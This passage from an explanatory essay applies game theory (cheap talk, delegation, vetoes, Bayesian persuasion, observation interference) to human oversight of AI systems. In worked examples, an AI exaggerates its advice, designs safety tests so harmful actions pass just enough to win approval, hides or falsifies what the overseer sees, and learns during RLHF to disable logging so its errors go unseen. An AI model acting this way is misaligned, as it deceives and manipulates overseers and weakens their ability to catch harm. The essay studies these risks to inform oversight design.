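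The models might also have reported coarsely if they had known how. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Two other reasoning models did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes corrected it and stated the true partition. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so it may have been applying a familiar formula to whatever number it received.

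The experiment gave the models no reason to be vague. Its "reader" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned to subtract any constant exaggeration. A model that reveals everything to such a reader has a loss of b², while one that uses the equilibrium intervals has a loss of b² plus the reader's error. Following the hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons.

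This makes the setting quite different from Crawford and Sobel's. In their game, the AI takes the human's response to each message as given and can gain by switching messages in a single state. Here, the response adjusts to the model's whole pattern of messages, much as if the model had committed to that pattern in advance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness is advantageous.

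The fitted reader also made an error that a human might make. It first read "Interval 7" as the number 7, grouping it with messages that gave the state itself, and so rated GPT-5.5's seven precise intervals as nearly uninformative. The corrected reader extracted about three times as much information from the same messages.

### Learning what to say from rewards

The language models had no chance to learn from the reader's reactions. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied an adviser that learns only from such reactions. It uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each state, it keeps an estimate of how well each message has worked, favours the messages with high estimates, and occasionally tries one at random. The decision-maker, by contrast, always knows the adviser's current strategy and responds optimally to it.

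When the two share a goal, the adviser learns to stop babbling. Suppose that by chance it sends one message slightly more often in state 0.2 than in other states. The decision-maker responds to that message with an action slightly closer to 0.2. The message then earns the adviser a higher reward in that state, so the adviser sends it there more often, and the message acquires a meaning. In 1,000 simulated runs with 21 possible states, all starting from babbling, the pair always obtained at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

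They didn't reach 100%, because the adviser's experiments make its messages less reliable. The decision-maker allows for the chance that a message is random by choosing an action slightly closer to 0.5. The adviser then exaggerates to compensate, and ends up using the same message for several states near each end of the range.

With a biased adviser, the learning never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser grouped the highest states under shared messages. It reported lower states almost exactly, but the meanings of its messages kept changing because, in each state, it learned to send the message that belonged to a slightly higher one. Eventually it sent the lowest message only in random experiments, so the decision-maker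 responded to that message with an action near 0.5. The adviser then began to use it in the middle states, and the cycle continued.

Even so, both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium. Exaggeration misled the decision-maker only until she adjusted to it, and in this model she adjusts at once. Calvano and colleagues show that their results hold if she has to learn, provided she learns faster than the adviser. They conjecture that if she learned more slowly, communication would become less informative and might collapse into babbling. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides were reinforcement learners and still exchanged substantial information.

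A human overseer could easily adapt more slowly than the AI system she oversees. If a developer updates a model every few weeks, its "low confidence" may mean something different by the time she has seen enough outcomes to interpret it. The encouraging results for language models and for Q-learning both depend on the recipient knowing what the adviser's statements currently mean.

An adviser that reduced its experimentation very slowly almost always reached fully exact reporting when interests were aligned, but reducing it too slowly lowered the adviser's payoff when they weren't. A designer who doesn't know whether the adviser is biased therefore can't choose a speed of learning that suits both cases.

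### Whether honesty training escapes the theorem

Crawford and Sobel assume that the adviser, here the AI, cares only about the action and not about what it says. If training removed the AI's bias, exact reports would be an equilibrium, which the theorem rules out only for a biased adviser. But training might instead leave the AI wanting a wider release while making it reluctant to state false numbers. Its payoff would then depend partly on what it says, so its messages would no longer be cheap talk.

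*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses an adviser that is reluctant to lie. Suppose that reporting r in state ω lowers the AI's utility by k × (r − ω)², where k measures its reluctance to lie. In the equilibrium Kartik focuses on, the AI still exaggerates, but by a predictable amount that approaches b/k as the state rises, where b is the AI's bias. The human can therefore undo the exaggeration, except near the top of the range, where the AI reports 1 for a whole group of states because no higher report is available.

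With b = 0.1 and k = 1, she can work out every state below about 0.86, and her expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk. A moderate reluctance to lie restores almost all the information lost to the bias, without changing what the AI wants her to do. As k grows, the AI's reports approach the truth, although it still groups some of the highest states together.

An honest AI can still mislead the human overseer if she expects it to exaggerate. If it truthfully reports 0.40 and she subtracts 0.1 to correct for exaggeration, she chooses 0.30. Kartik finds that even an adviser who dislikes lying keeps inflating its claims for this reason. Honesty training therefore helps most if the human knows it has worked, so the uncertainty about alignment discussed in the previous section matters here too.

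The kind of honesty that training produces also matters. In the two-message equilibrium, the AI could truthfully say "at least 0.3" when the state is 0.9. A model that avoids false statements but can be vague could therefore convey no more than a strategic one. To convey more, it would have to volunteer precise figures, or the human would have to know that it never lies and consider why it was being vague.

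The theorem also assumes that she knows the size and direction of the bias, but she may not know these for a deployed system. *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that a language model's own values can silently shape its answers. In one test, a user weighing a job offer asks for research papers, and the model has a potential conflict of interest because of the company that made it. The test checks whether the model mentions the conflict in its reasoning or its answer. If the model mentions it in neither, the user doesn't know there is anything to correct for.

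Truthfulness in one game also does not guarantee truthfulness elsewhere. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that models favoured sponsored products in their recommendations, but that a short added request from the user removed this effect in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A user who knew enough to ask could therefore correct for ordinary commercial bias, but not where the recommendation could do the most damage.

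## Who gets the final say, and within what limits

A human who keeps the final choice gets vaguer advice as a result. In the software-release example, an AI with a bias of 0.1 can credibly tell her only "low" or "high", although it knows the best share exactly. If she let the AI choose the share, it would have no reason to be vague.

Suppose she delegates without setting any limits. The AI picks its favourite, ω + b, in every state, so she always misses her best share by b and loses b². If she acted on her prior instead, she would lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Full delegation is better for her when b is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.289.

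Delegation also beats advice throughout that range. When the AI can use N messages, advice loses her

1/(12N²) + (N² − 1) × b²/3

as Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, calculate. With two messages this is 1/48 + b², which is always more than b², and with three or more messages the bias counts for even more. So whenever the AI has anything useful to say, she would do better to let it decide. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, the result is stranger. Nothing the AI says about the right share is credible, but she still gains by letting it pick one.

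This fits a general result from *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002). A principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him if their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. If the overseer already knew that the best share was between 0.4 and 0.6, she would lose only 0.0033 by acting on her prior, and full delegation would do better only if the bias were below about 0.058.

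Dessein also finds cases where the principal, here the human overseer, should hand control to an intermediary. If the AI's bias is 0.25, the overseer loses 0.0625 by delegating fully to it. If she instead gives the decision to a manager whose bias is 0.125, halfway between hers and the AI's, the AI's bias relative to the manager is only 0.125, so it can credibly send him one of two distinct messages. The overseer then loses 1/48 + 0.125² from the imprecise advice and another 0.125² from the manager's bias. The total is about 0.052, which is less than she loses under full delegation.

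### Delegation with a cap

She can do better still by letting the AI choose any share up to a maximum c. The AI picks ω + b if that is at most c, and c otherwise, so the cap binds when ω is above c − b.

Changing c affects the outcome only in the states where the cap binds. In all of them the action is c, so with squared losses the best c is the average of those states. The cap binds from c − b up to 1, which gives

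c = (c − b + 1)/2, so c = 1 − b

With this cap, she loses b² in states below 1 − 2b. In states above that point, the action is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by at most b. Her expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³. At a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. It binds in a fifth of cases and reduces her expected loss from 0.010 to 0.0087.

| Bias | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Best cap | Loss with that cap |
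|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.0016 | 0.96 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The cap matters most at larger biases. At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than ignoring the AI, but capped delegation loses only 0.054. At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to the overseer's prior mean and binds in every state, so the AI has no discretion.

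In this model, replacing the cap with a neutral arbitrator would not help the overseer. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) studied arbitration, in which both sides commit to following a third party's recommendation. Jain and Roy note that the best arbitration gives her the same payoff as the best delegation.

The cap does require her to keep her word. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, point out that delegation is equivalent to a cheap-talk game in which the human moves first and commits to her response to each message. A cap of 0.9 is then a promise to follow every recommendation up to 0.9. She will be tempted to break it, because when the AI picks 0.5 she can work out that 0.4 would suit her better. If the AI expects her to do this, it will exaggerate, and its messages will again convey only "low" or "high".

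When there are several decisions, limits can work even if the AI is very biased. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows this for two decisions at biases of 0.5 and above, where separate caps would leave the AI no discretion. Suppose the AI chooses the release shares for two unrelated products, and the overseer requires only that the shares add up to at most 1. The AI is biased toward larger shares for both, so it makes them add up to exactly 1, but it still gives more to the product that deserves more. The overseer's loss per product is 1/24, half what it would be if she decided from her prior alone, and it doesn't grow with the bias.

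### How the prior sets the limits

The human sets the cap based on her prior, before the AI has observed anything. The AI then uses its information to choose any level up to it, so her prior affects the outcome only when the AI would otherwise exceed the cap.

If she had thought the best share was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the same reasoning with a bias of 0.1 would have put the cap at 0.5. If the best share is actually 0.9, the AI knows this but can release to only half the users, and she loses 0.16. Nothing the AI knows or says can change the cap, so her prior has the most influence in the cases it ruled out.

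The prior can also change the form of the best limits. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the human should allow a single unbroken range of actions, and shows that they hold when preferences are sufficiently aligned in its setting. But *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example where a gap in the range is better. In the terms used here, the bias is 0.1 and the best share for the human is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If she allows only those two shares, the AI picks 0.4 when it would prefer 0.5 and 0.9 when it would prefer 1, so she loses nothing. Under the best cap, 0.9, the AI would take 0.5 when 0.4 is best for her, and she would lose 0.005 on average.

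This works because the AI has to choose between a share slightly below the one it wants and one far above it. Anesi and Seidmann find the same effect when the state takes a small number of evenly spaced values. The human then excludes some intermediate actions as well as the highest ones, and the AI never gets exactly what it wants.

They also show that, at intermediate biases, she may prefer an agent who knows less. At a bias of 0.2, her loss under the best cap is 0.029 if the AI knows the best share exactly. If the AI can tell only whether the best share is above or below one half, she can allow just 0.25 and 0.75. The AI then picks the right one each time, because when the best share is below one half, 0.25 is closer than 0.75 to the AI's own favourite. Her loss is 1/48, or about 0.021, all of it due to what the AI doesn't know.

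All of this assumes she has a definite prior. If she knows only the average state and wants the best guarantee against every distribution with that average, Jia finds that she should draw the cap at random and tell the agent the result. Any fixed cap does badly against some distribution, and randomising protects her by spreading that risk. A higher average state shifts the random cap upwards, and a larger bias shifts it downwards. If she has no prior over the state at all, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) recommends guaranteeing the agent some default actions and randomising how much further discretion to grant.

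She may also be unsure of the bias. Jain and Roy consider a bias that depends on something neither side knows yet, such as future demand, and ask whether the human should commission a public study of it. Suppose the bias is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. If the study reveals which it is, she can set the right cap each time and loses 0.015 on average. Without the study, both sides act on an average bias of 0.1, and she loses only 0.0087. Ignorance helps her because it moderates the AI's choices, and her losses grow more than proportionally with the bias. But if the two possible values are 0 and 0.8, the study reduces her loss from 0.075 to 0.042, because it tells her when to withdraw the AI's discretion altogether. (The study here also informs the AI. If only she learned the bias, the first result might not hold.)

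### A veto over the AI's proposals

An overseer often has less power than these models give her. A reviewer who can merge or block an AI's code can't replace it with the code she would have written. In the release example, suppose the AI proposes a share and the human can only accept or refuse it. If she refuses, the share defaults to 0, meaning release to nobody.

In an extreme case, the AI has a bias of 1 or more and would like to release to everyone whatever the state, so it always proposes a share of 1. The overseer learns nothing from this proposal and still expects the best share to be 0.5. That is equally far from 0 and 1, so she is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and she accepts. Her average loss is 1/3, the same as if she refused everything. Although she has the final say on every release, she loses four times as much as she would by ignoring the AI and choosing 0.5 herself.

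So a veto guarantees her only the value of the default. With a default of 0.3, the highest share she would accept from this AI is 0.7, and she would lose about 0.123. With a default of 0.5, she would accept no share above 0.5 and would lose 0.083. An overseer facing a strongly biased AI may benefit more from choosing the default that follows a refusal than from having the right to refuse.

At a small bias, the veto can do harm. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the default is 0. If the AI always proposed its favourite share, she could work out the state from the proposal and would refuse whenever her best share was below 0.1, because releasing to nobody would then be closer to it. The AI would respond by exaggerating to get small releases past her, which would make her suspicious of somewhat larger proposals too. In one equilibrium, she accepts nothing below 0.4:

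| Best share for her | Result | Contribution to her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | No release | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | The AI proposes 0.4 and she accepts | 0.0087 |
| Above 0.3 | The AI proposes its favourite and she accepts | 0.0070 |

When she sees a proposal of 0.4, her best share is 0.2 on average, so she is just willing to accept. In total she loses 0.016, compared with 0.010 if she gave up the veto and let the AI decide. Dessein similarly concludes that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme.

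The overseer also has a veto in the approval example, where the default is worth 0. If the AI gains from every approval, the veto protects her from its bad proposals but gets her none of the value of the good ones.

### Authority and the incentive to find out

So far, the human's information has been fixed. But she can often learn more with effort, and whether she makes that effort depends on who decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real (effective) authority to a firm that must give the final say to either a human employee or an AI.

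The AI takes over the boss's research. It learns the projects' payoffs with probability E and then picks or recommends the firm's favourite, worth B to the firm. The employee, whose own favourite is worth αB to the firm, learns them with probability e, which rises with his effort. Whoever has formal authority chooses if informed, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. The firm therefore expects

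- e × αB + (1 − e) × EB if the employee has authority
- EB + (1 − E) × e × αB if the AI has authority

If the employee puts in the same effort either way, the firm does better with the AI in charge, because the AI's choice serves the firm better. But the employee works less when the AI is in charge, since his findings matter only if the AI has found nothing. Athey and colleagues call this falling asleep at the wheel.

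The table shows an example with α = 0.8, where the employee values the firm's favourite half as much as his own. The cost of effort rises with its square and is set so that he would always learn the payoffs if there were no AI.

| AI's chance of learning the payoffs | Employee's chance if he decides | Firm's payoff | Employee's chance if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.80B | 1.00 | 0.80B |
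| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.73B | 0.70 | 0.69B |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.74B | 0.40 | 0.73B |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.85B | 0.10 | 0.91B |

At 0.6, the firm does slightly better by leaving the decision to the employee, even though his favourite project is worth less to the firm than the AI's choice. It would do better still with no AI. If the AI is in charge, the firm gains from having it only when it learns the payoffs more than 75% of the time. Because the human in this model stops looking for information, he loses real authority well before the AI is reliable enough to justify that loss.

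Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes want a worse AI than it could build. The firm might choose an "unreliable" AI so that the employee keeps making an effort. If the employee has authority, the firm might even choose an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards projects he dislikes, to give him a reason to find a better one himself. An antagonistic AI would be risky for safety oversight, where the human may miss a bad recommendation. This risk doesn't arise in the model, which assumes that an informed human always sees each project's true payoffs.

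Giving the human the right to decide can therefore also keep her informed, a benefit the release example leaves out. But it does not always change the result. Deimen and Szalay describe a case where the informed party honestly reports its conclusions without the underlying observations, and the other party accepts the advice as given. The informed party then gets its way regardless of who has formal authority.

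### When delegation is worth the conflict

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, reverses the roles by having the designer of a prediction algorithm see its output and then either act on it or leave the decision to a human, who has private information and possibly different aims. Xu's example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Cases above certain thresholds go straight to investigation, and a social worker decides the rest. The social worker may have information the algorithm lacks, but may also investigate too little because the burden of investigating falls on him.

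Xu proves that, with two states and two actions, delegation strictly helps if and only if the agent's information could lead him to either action and the principal would agree with his choice in both cases if she saw that information. The same condition applies when the informed agent is an AI. In the approval example, the human needs a 90% chance of safety to go ahead, while an AI that weighs harm at −1 needs only 50%. With a test that is 95% accurate, the AI's probability of safety ends up at 0.95 or 0.05. The human would agree with its choice in both cases, so delegating gains her 0.25 on average. With a test that is 80% accurate, the probability ends up at 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.8 the AI goes ahead but the human would not, so delegating loses her 0.5 on average.

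Delegation can also become worse for the overseer as the agent becomes better informed. Suppose the prior probability of safety is 0.3. If the AI's test is only 60% accurate, even a good result leaves the probability of safety below 0.5, so the AI never acts and the overseer gets 0. At 80% accuracy, a good result raises the probability to about 0.63, so the AI acts and she loses an average of 1.02. Delegation benefits her only when the test is accurate enough that a good result would persuade her to act too. At 99% accuracy, she gains an average of about 0.23.

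Xu concludes that, unless the human is perfectly aligned or the signals reveal the state, a human-in-the-loop policy that requires him to always make the decision leads to strictly worse decisions in some cases, even compared with having no human or no algorithm. Giving him the most accurate possible prediction can have the same effect.

### Policies agreed in advance

A cap and a veto both give one side a fixed right. Two parties with different beliefs could instead agree on a policy that sets how much weight each will get as events unfold. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties, such as two nations or a couple buying a domestic robot, who jointly obtain a machine to act for them. The parties have different aims and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes.

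Critch asked which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. He proved that such a policy starts with a weight for each party and always chooses the action that maximises the sum, over the two parties, of

starting weight × probability the party gave to the observations so far × expected value of the action to that party, by their own beliefs

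A party whose beliefs predict events better gains influence over what the machine believes, as one would expect. More surprisingly, that party also gains influence over whose interests the machine serves.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet, to an equal split, although they know that one of them will get nothing. A machine that gave them fixed, equal weights would split the cake equally.

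Now suppose the two parties are a human and an AI system. The human starts with a weight of 0.9 and the AI with 0.1. The human gives each observation that occurs a probability of 0.5, and the AI gives it 0.8. The ratio of their weights starts at 9 to 1 in her favour and is divided by 1.6 each time:

| Observations | Human's weight | AI's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
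| 4 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If the outcome the AI favours happens every time, the human overseer no longer has the larger weight after five observations. If it happens 80% of the time, as the AI expects, this typically takes about 11 observations. She may still agree to the policy willingly, because she believes the AI is overconfident and expects its weight to fall.

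The same rule can settle the disagreement between two parties who share a payoff but have different priors. In the earlier example, where the prior probability of harm is 0.5 for her and 0.05 for the AI, an agreed policy would use a weighted average of the two. If the evidence favours safety by 5 to 1, her prior still leads to refusal if she negotiated a starting weight above about 0.68 for it. Below that weight, the policy is to approve.

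Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent of this kind for a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach the first goal and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach a second goal and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second goal, then turned towards the first after eight successful moves.

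In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover. Under such a policy, a human who is certain of something and turns out to be wrong would lose all her influence, however large her starting weight.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each step. In the first world, the second party thought the agent would probably reach its goal until the agent turned, and then the party's expectations fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. A human who could still switch the system off might do so at that point, and an AI that expected this would have less reason to accept the agreement.

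Critch does not recommend the rule as a way to share control. Pareto optimality alone is a weak requirement, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other also meets it, and his theorem does not account for what each party could get by refusing to agree. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he said that the formula could lead people to accept an agreement that looks excellent under their mistaken beliefs but leaves them badly off. He would rather the parties share information before they agree, so that none of them loses control through an uninformed bet.

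## When the AI shapes what the human sees

A human who has the final say still depends on the evidence she sees, and the AI may be able to choose that evidence. It can influence her this way without lying, for instance by picking which test to run or filtering a list before she reads it.

### Choosing the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing what information she gets. The sender commits to a test in advance and cannot distort or conceal the result. The receiver knows how the test works. In their main example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although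 she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The same thing can happen in the approval example. Suppose the AI gains 1 from every approval and can choose the safety test. With no test, the human refuses everything. With a perfect test, she approves the safe half of actions. The AI does better with a test that passes every safe action and one harmful action in nine. A pass then raises her probability of safety to exactly 0.9, the least she needs to approve, and she does so in 0.5 + 0.5/9, or 55.6%, of cases. Her average payoff is

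0.5 × 1 − (0.5/9) × 9 = 0

This is what she would get by refusing everything, so a test that is right in 94% of cases is worth nothing to her.

No test could persuade her more often. Let s be her prior probability of safety, t the probability at which she approves, and q the share of cases in which she approves. She approves only when safety is at least t, so at least a fraction t of the actions she approves must be safe. Those actions can't outnumber all the safe ones, which gives

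t × q ≤ s, so q ≤ s/t

Here the limit is 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%. The prior therefore caps how often the AI can persuade her, however cleverly it designs the test.

| Prior probability of safety | Approvals with no test | Approvals with the AI's best test | Her payoff with that test | Her payoff with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 11% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 56% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 89% | 0 | 0.80 |
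| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In every row, the AI's best test leaves the human overseer exactly as well off as she would have been without a test. In the last row, she approves by default, and the AI does best by revealing nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems by thinking about beliefs instead of tests. Bayes' rule requires only that the receiver's beliefs after the test average out to her prior, and any set of beliefs with that property comes from some test. In the approval example, the AI splits a belief of 0.5 into a belief of 0.9 with probability 5/9 and a belief of 0 with probability 4/9. In general, they plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. The curve's height at the prior is the most the sender can get. Here the AI's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.9, so the curve is a straight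 line up to that point, with a height of 5/9 at 0.5.

They also show that two features of this test hold generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right, so the human in the approval example never refuses a safe action. When she is uncertain, she is effectively indifferent between two actions.

Even a small conflict of interest produces this result. If the AI gained 1 when she approved a safe action and only 0.01 when she approved a harmful one, it would still choose the test that passes one harmful action in nine. If it instead lost 0.01 when she approved a harmful action, it would choose the perfect test, and her average payoff would rise from 0 to 0.5.

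She could protect herself by committing to a stricter standard. If she approved only actions that were at least 99% likely to be safe, the AI's best test would pass one in every 99 harmful actions, and her average payoff would be about 0.45. The AI would still prefer this to no approvals, since it would get approval in 50.5% of cases. But she would have to refuse an action that a test had shown to be 95% likely to be safe, even though approving it would gain her 0.5 on average.

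### If the AI cannot commit

If the human can't see the test, the AI's report of the result is cheap talk, and she refuses everything. The AI loses all its approvals, so it would gain from being able to commit in advance to how it reports. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) cites a general result by Lipnowski and Ravid for a sender that cares only about which action the receiver takes. If the receiver has finitely many actions, then for almost every prior the sender either gets its ideal outcome from cheap talk or would gain from being able to commit.

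*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the cases in between. The sender announces a test, and the receiver sees its true result with probability c. Otherwise, the sender secretly chooses what she sees. In the approval example, an AI that can interfere always shows a pass, so at least a fraction 1 − c of harmful actions pass. She approves only if at most one in nine harmful actions pass, so c must be at least 8/9.

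Above that level, the AI makes up for its lower credibility by announcing a stricter test. At c = 0.95, it chooses one that passes only 6.4% of harmful actions. Together with the interference, one harmful action in nine still passes, and she still approves 55.6% of the time. Just below 8/9, even a perfect test can't persuade her, and approvals fall to zero. (This is the limit of 1/9 from the earlier case of an AI that might be misaligned, because in both cases she has to allow for a "safe" that means nothing.)

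When the receiver has more than two actions, it can benefit from the sender becoming less credible. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a national leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. If the bank is fully independent, the leader chooses a vague report. The firm invests 1.5 on average and earns 0.25, the same as with no report. If the leader can override the bank a third of the time, only a fully revealing report can justify the large investment. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's profit rises to 0.33. If the leader can override the bank more often than that, no report can justify the large investment, so the leader does best to reveal nothing, and the firm invests 1. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever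 the sender can gain from persuasion, a sudden collapse like this occurs for some prior and some level of credibility.

A sender might also run a test several times in private and publish only the result it likes. Suppose the AI runs its original test twice and shows the human a pass if it gets one. If errors in the two runs are independent, 21% of harmful actions now pass, and a human who knows this refuses to approve the action. The AI can respond by choosing a test that passes only 5.7% of harmful actions per run, so that one in nine passes at least one of the two runs. The human then approves as often as before and still gains nothing.

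*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds equilibria like this one. In them, the test can differ substantially from the standard one, but the receiver ends up with the same beliefs because she accounts for the sender's choice of what to disclose. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender who cannot promise to avoid extra private tests is worse off for it only if the receiver is unsure of the sender's capacity to run them. So an overseer who knows exactly how many times a developer can rerun a safety evaluation may avoid being fooled, but that knowledge alone doesn't make the evaluation useful to her.

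### Why an AI with the same goal might hide information

An AI can have reasons to hide things from a human even when the two have no conflict of interest, as Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, the human and the AI receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what she values, and the AI has to learn it. In the paper's version, each sees only part of the state.

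An action is observation-interfering if an alternative action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but gives the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who saw the first could simulate the second without knowing the state, but not the other way round. A blurred photograph is less informative than the original in this sense, because anyone with the original could blur it.

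The first reason to interfere is to pass on something the AI knows. A human asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only some of them will work with her other software, and only the AI knows which. It can't speak to her, but it can remove entries from the list. If, for illustration, six versions are available and two would work, she succeeds a third of the time by picking at random from the full list. If the AI removes the four that won't work, she succeeds every time, and she doesn't need to know that the list has changed. In the approval example, an AI that forwards only safe proposals does much the same thing.

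Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what the human knows. From the shorter list alone, she learns less about what is available. But if she knows that the AI removes only incompatible versions, she also learns which ones will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition that compares the AI's whole policy with alternatives instead of judging single actions. They prove that in some optimal pair of strategies, the AI never interferes in this second sense. The AI also doesn't need to interfere through single actions if it has no private information or can tell her everything it has observed.

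The AI's second reason to interfere is to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines for a computing job, and both use ordinary processors. She has a strong preference between ordinary processors and graphics chips, which the AI will need to know later when it schedules jobs for her. If she picks the better of the two machines, her choice won't reveal this preference. The AI can instead make one machine look as if it uses graphics chips and see which she picks. This is interference under both definitions, and it is hard to distinguish from lying to her. The AI doesn't need to do this if the two can talk freely, or if she is willing to use her choices as a code for her preferences.

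The third reason is human error. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when the difference between options is large. For example, a human must pick one of two settings for a command. The better setting is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the other is worth 0. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth its average of 4. At one level of rationality in their model, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual lowers her average because it makes her much more likely to choose wrongly when the better setting is worth 1, and only slightly less likely to when it is worth 7.

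The difference is small, and it doesn't shrink steadily as the human becomes more rational. In this example, the AI prefers the manual for a very error-prone human and the summary for a more careful one. For a perfectly rational human, the two are equally good.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number, the AI sees only the second for some or all of the products, and the AI can hide products from her. If the AI sees all five of its numbers and she reliably picks the best product on her screen, the averages follow from the set-up:

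| Products the AI hides | Average value of her choice |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| The worst 2 or 3 by the AI's number | 1.42 |
| All but the AI's favourite | 1.33 |
| (Both know everything) | 1.48 |

If the AI hides some of the products, the decision can draw on both sides' information, but if it hides four, only one is left and the AI has made the choice for the human. In the simulations, when the human chose almost at random, an AI that saw only two of its numbers still did best by hiding four products. When the AI had no private observations, hiding any product only did harm.

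A human who knows the AI's policy will not form systematically false beliefs in any of these cases. She is less certain than she could have been, but her probabilities still match how often things happen, so Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. They also warn that a real AI may be imperfectly aligned, and that its interference might then harm the human. An overseer who finds that a system has filtered her list can't tell from the list alone which case she is in. Knowing whether the system could have told her what it knew would help, because if it could, the first reason for filtering doesn't apply.

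### Learning from evaluators who see only part of the picture

AI developers commonly train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the person giving the ratings sees only part of what happened, the model's reward depends on what she believes it achieved, even if she is wrong.

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an AI installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she does best not to run it and gets 0. If the AI turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. An AI that shares her goal therefore turns logging on, even though the log will show her if the installation failed.

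Suppose an evaluator scores the AI 1 when she sees no error and 0 when she sees an error. With logging on, the AI averages 0.5. With logging off, it gets 1 every time, so it learns in training to keep the log off.

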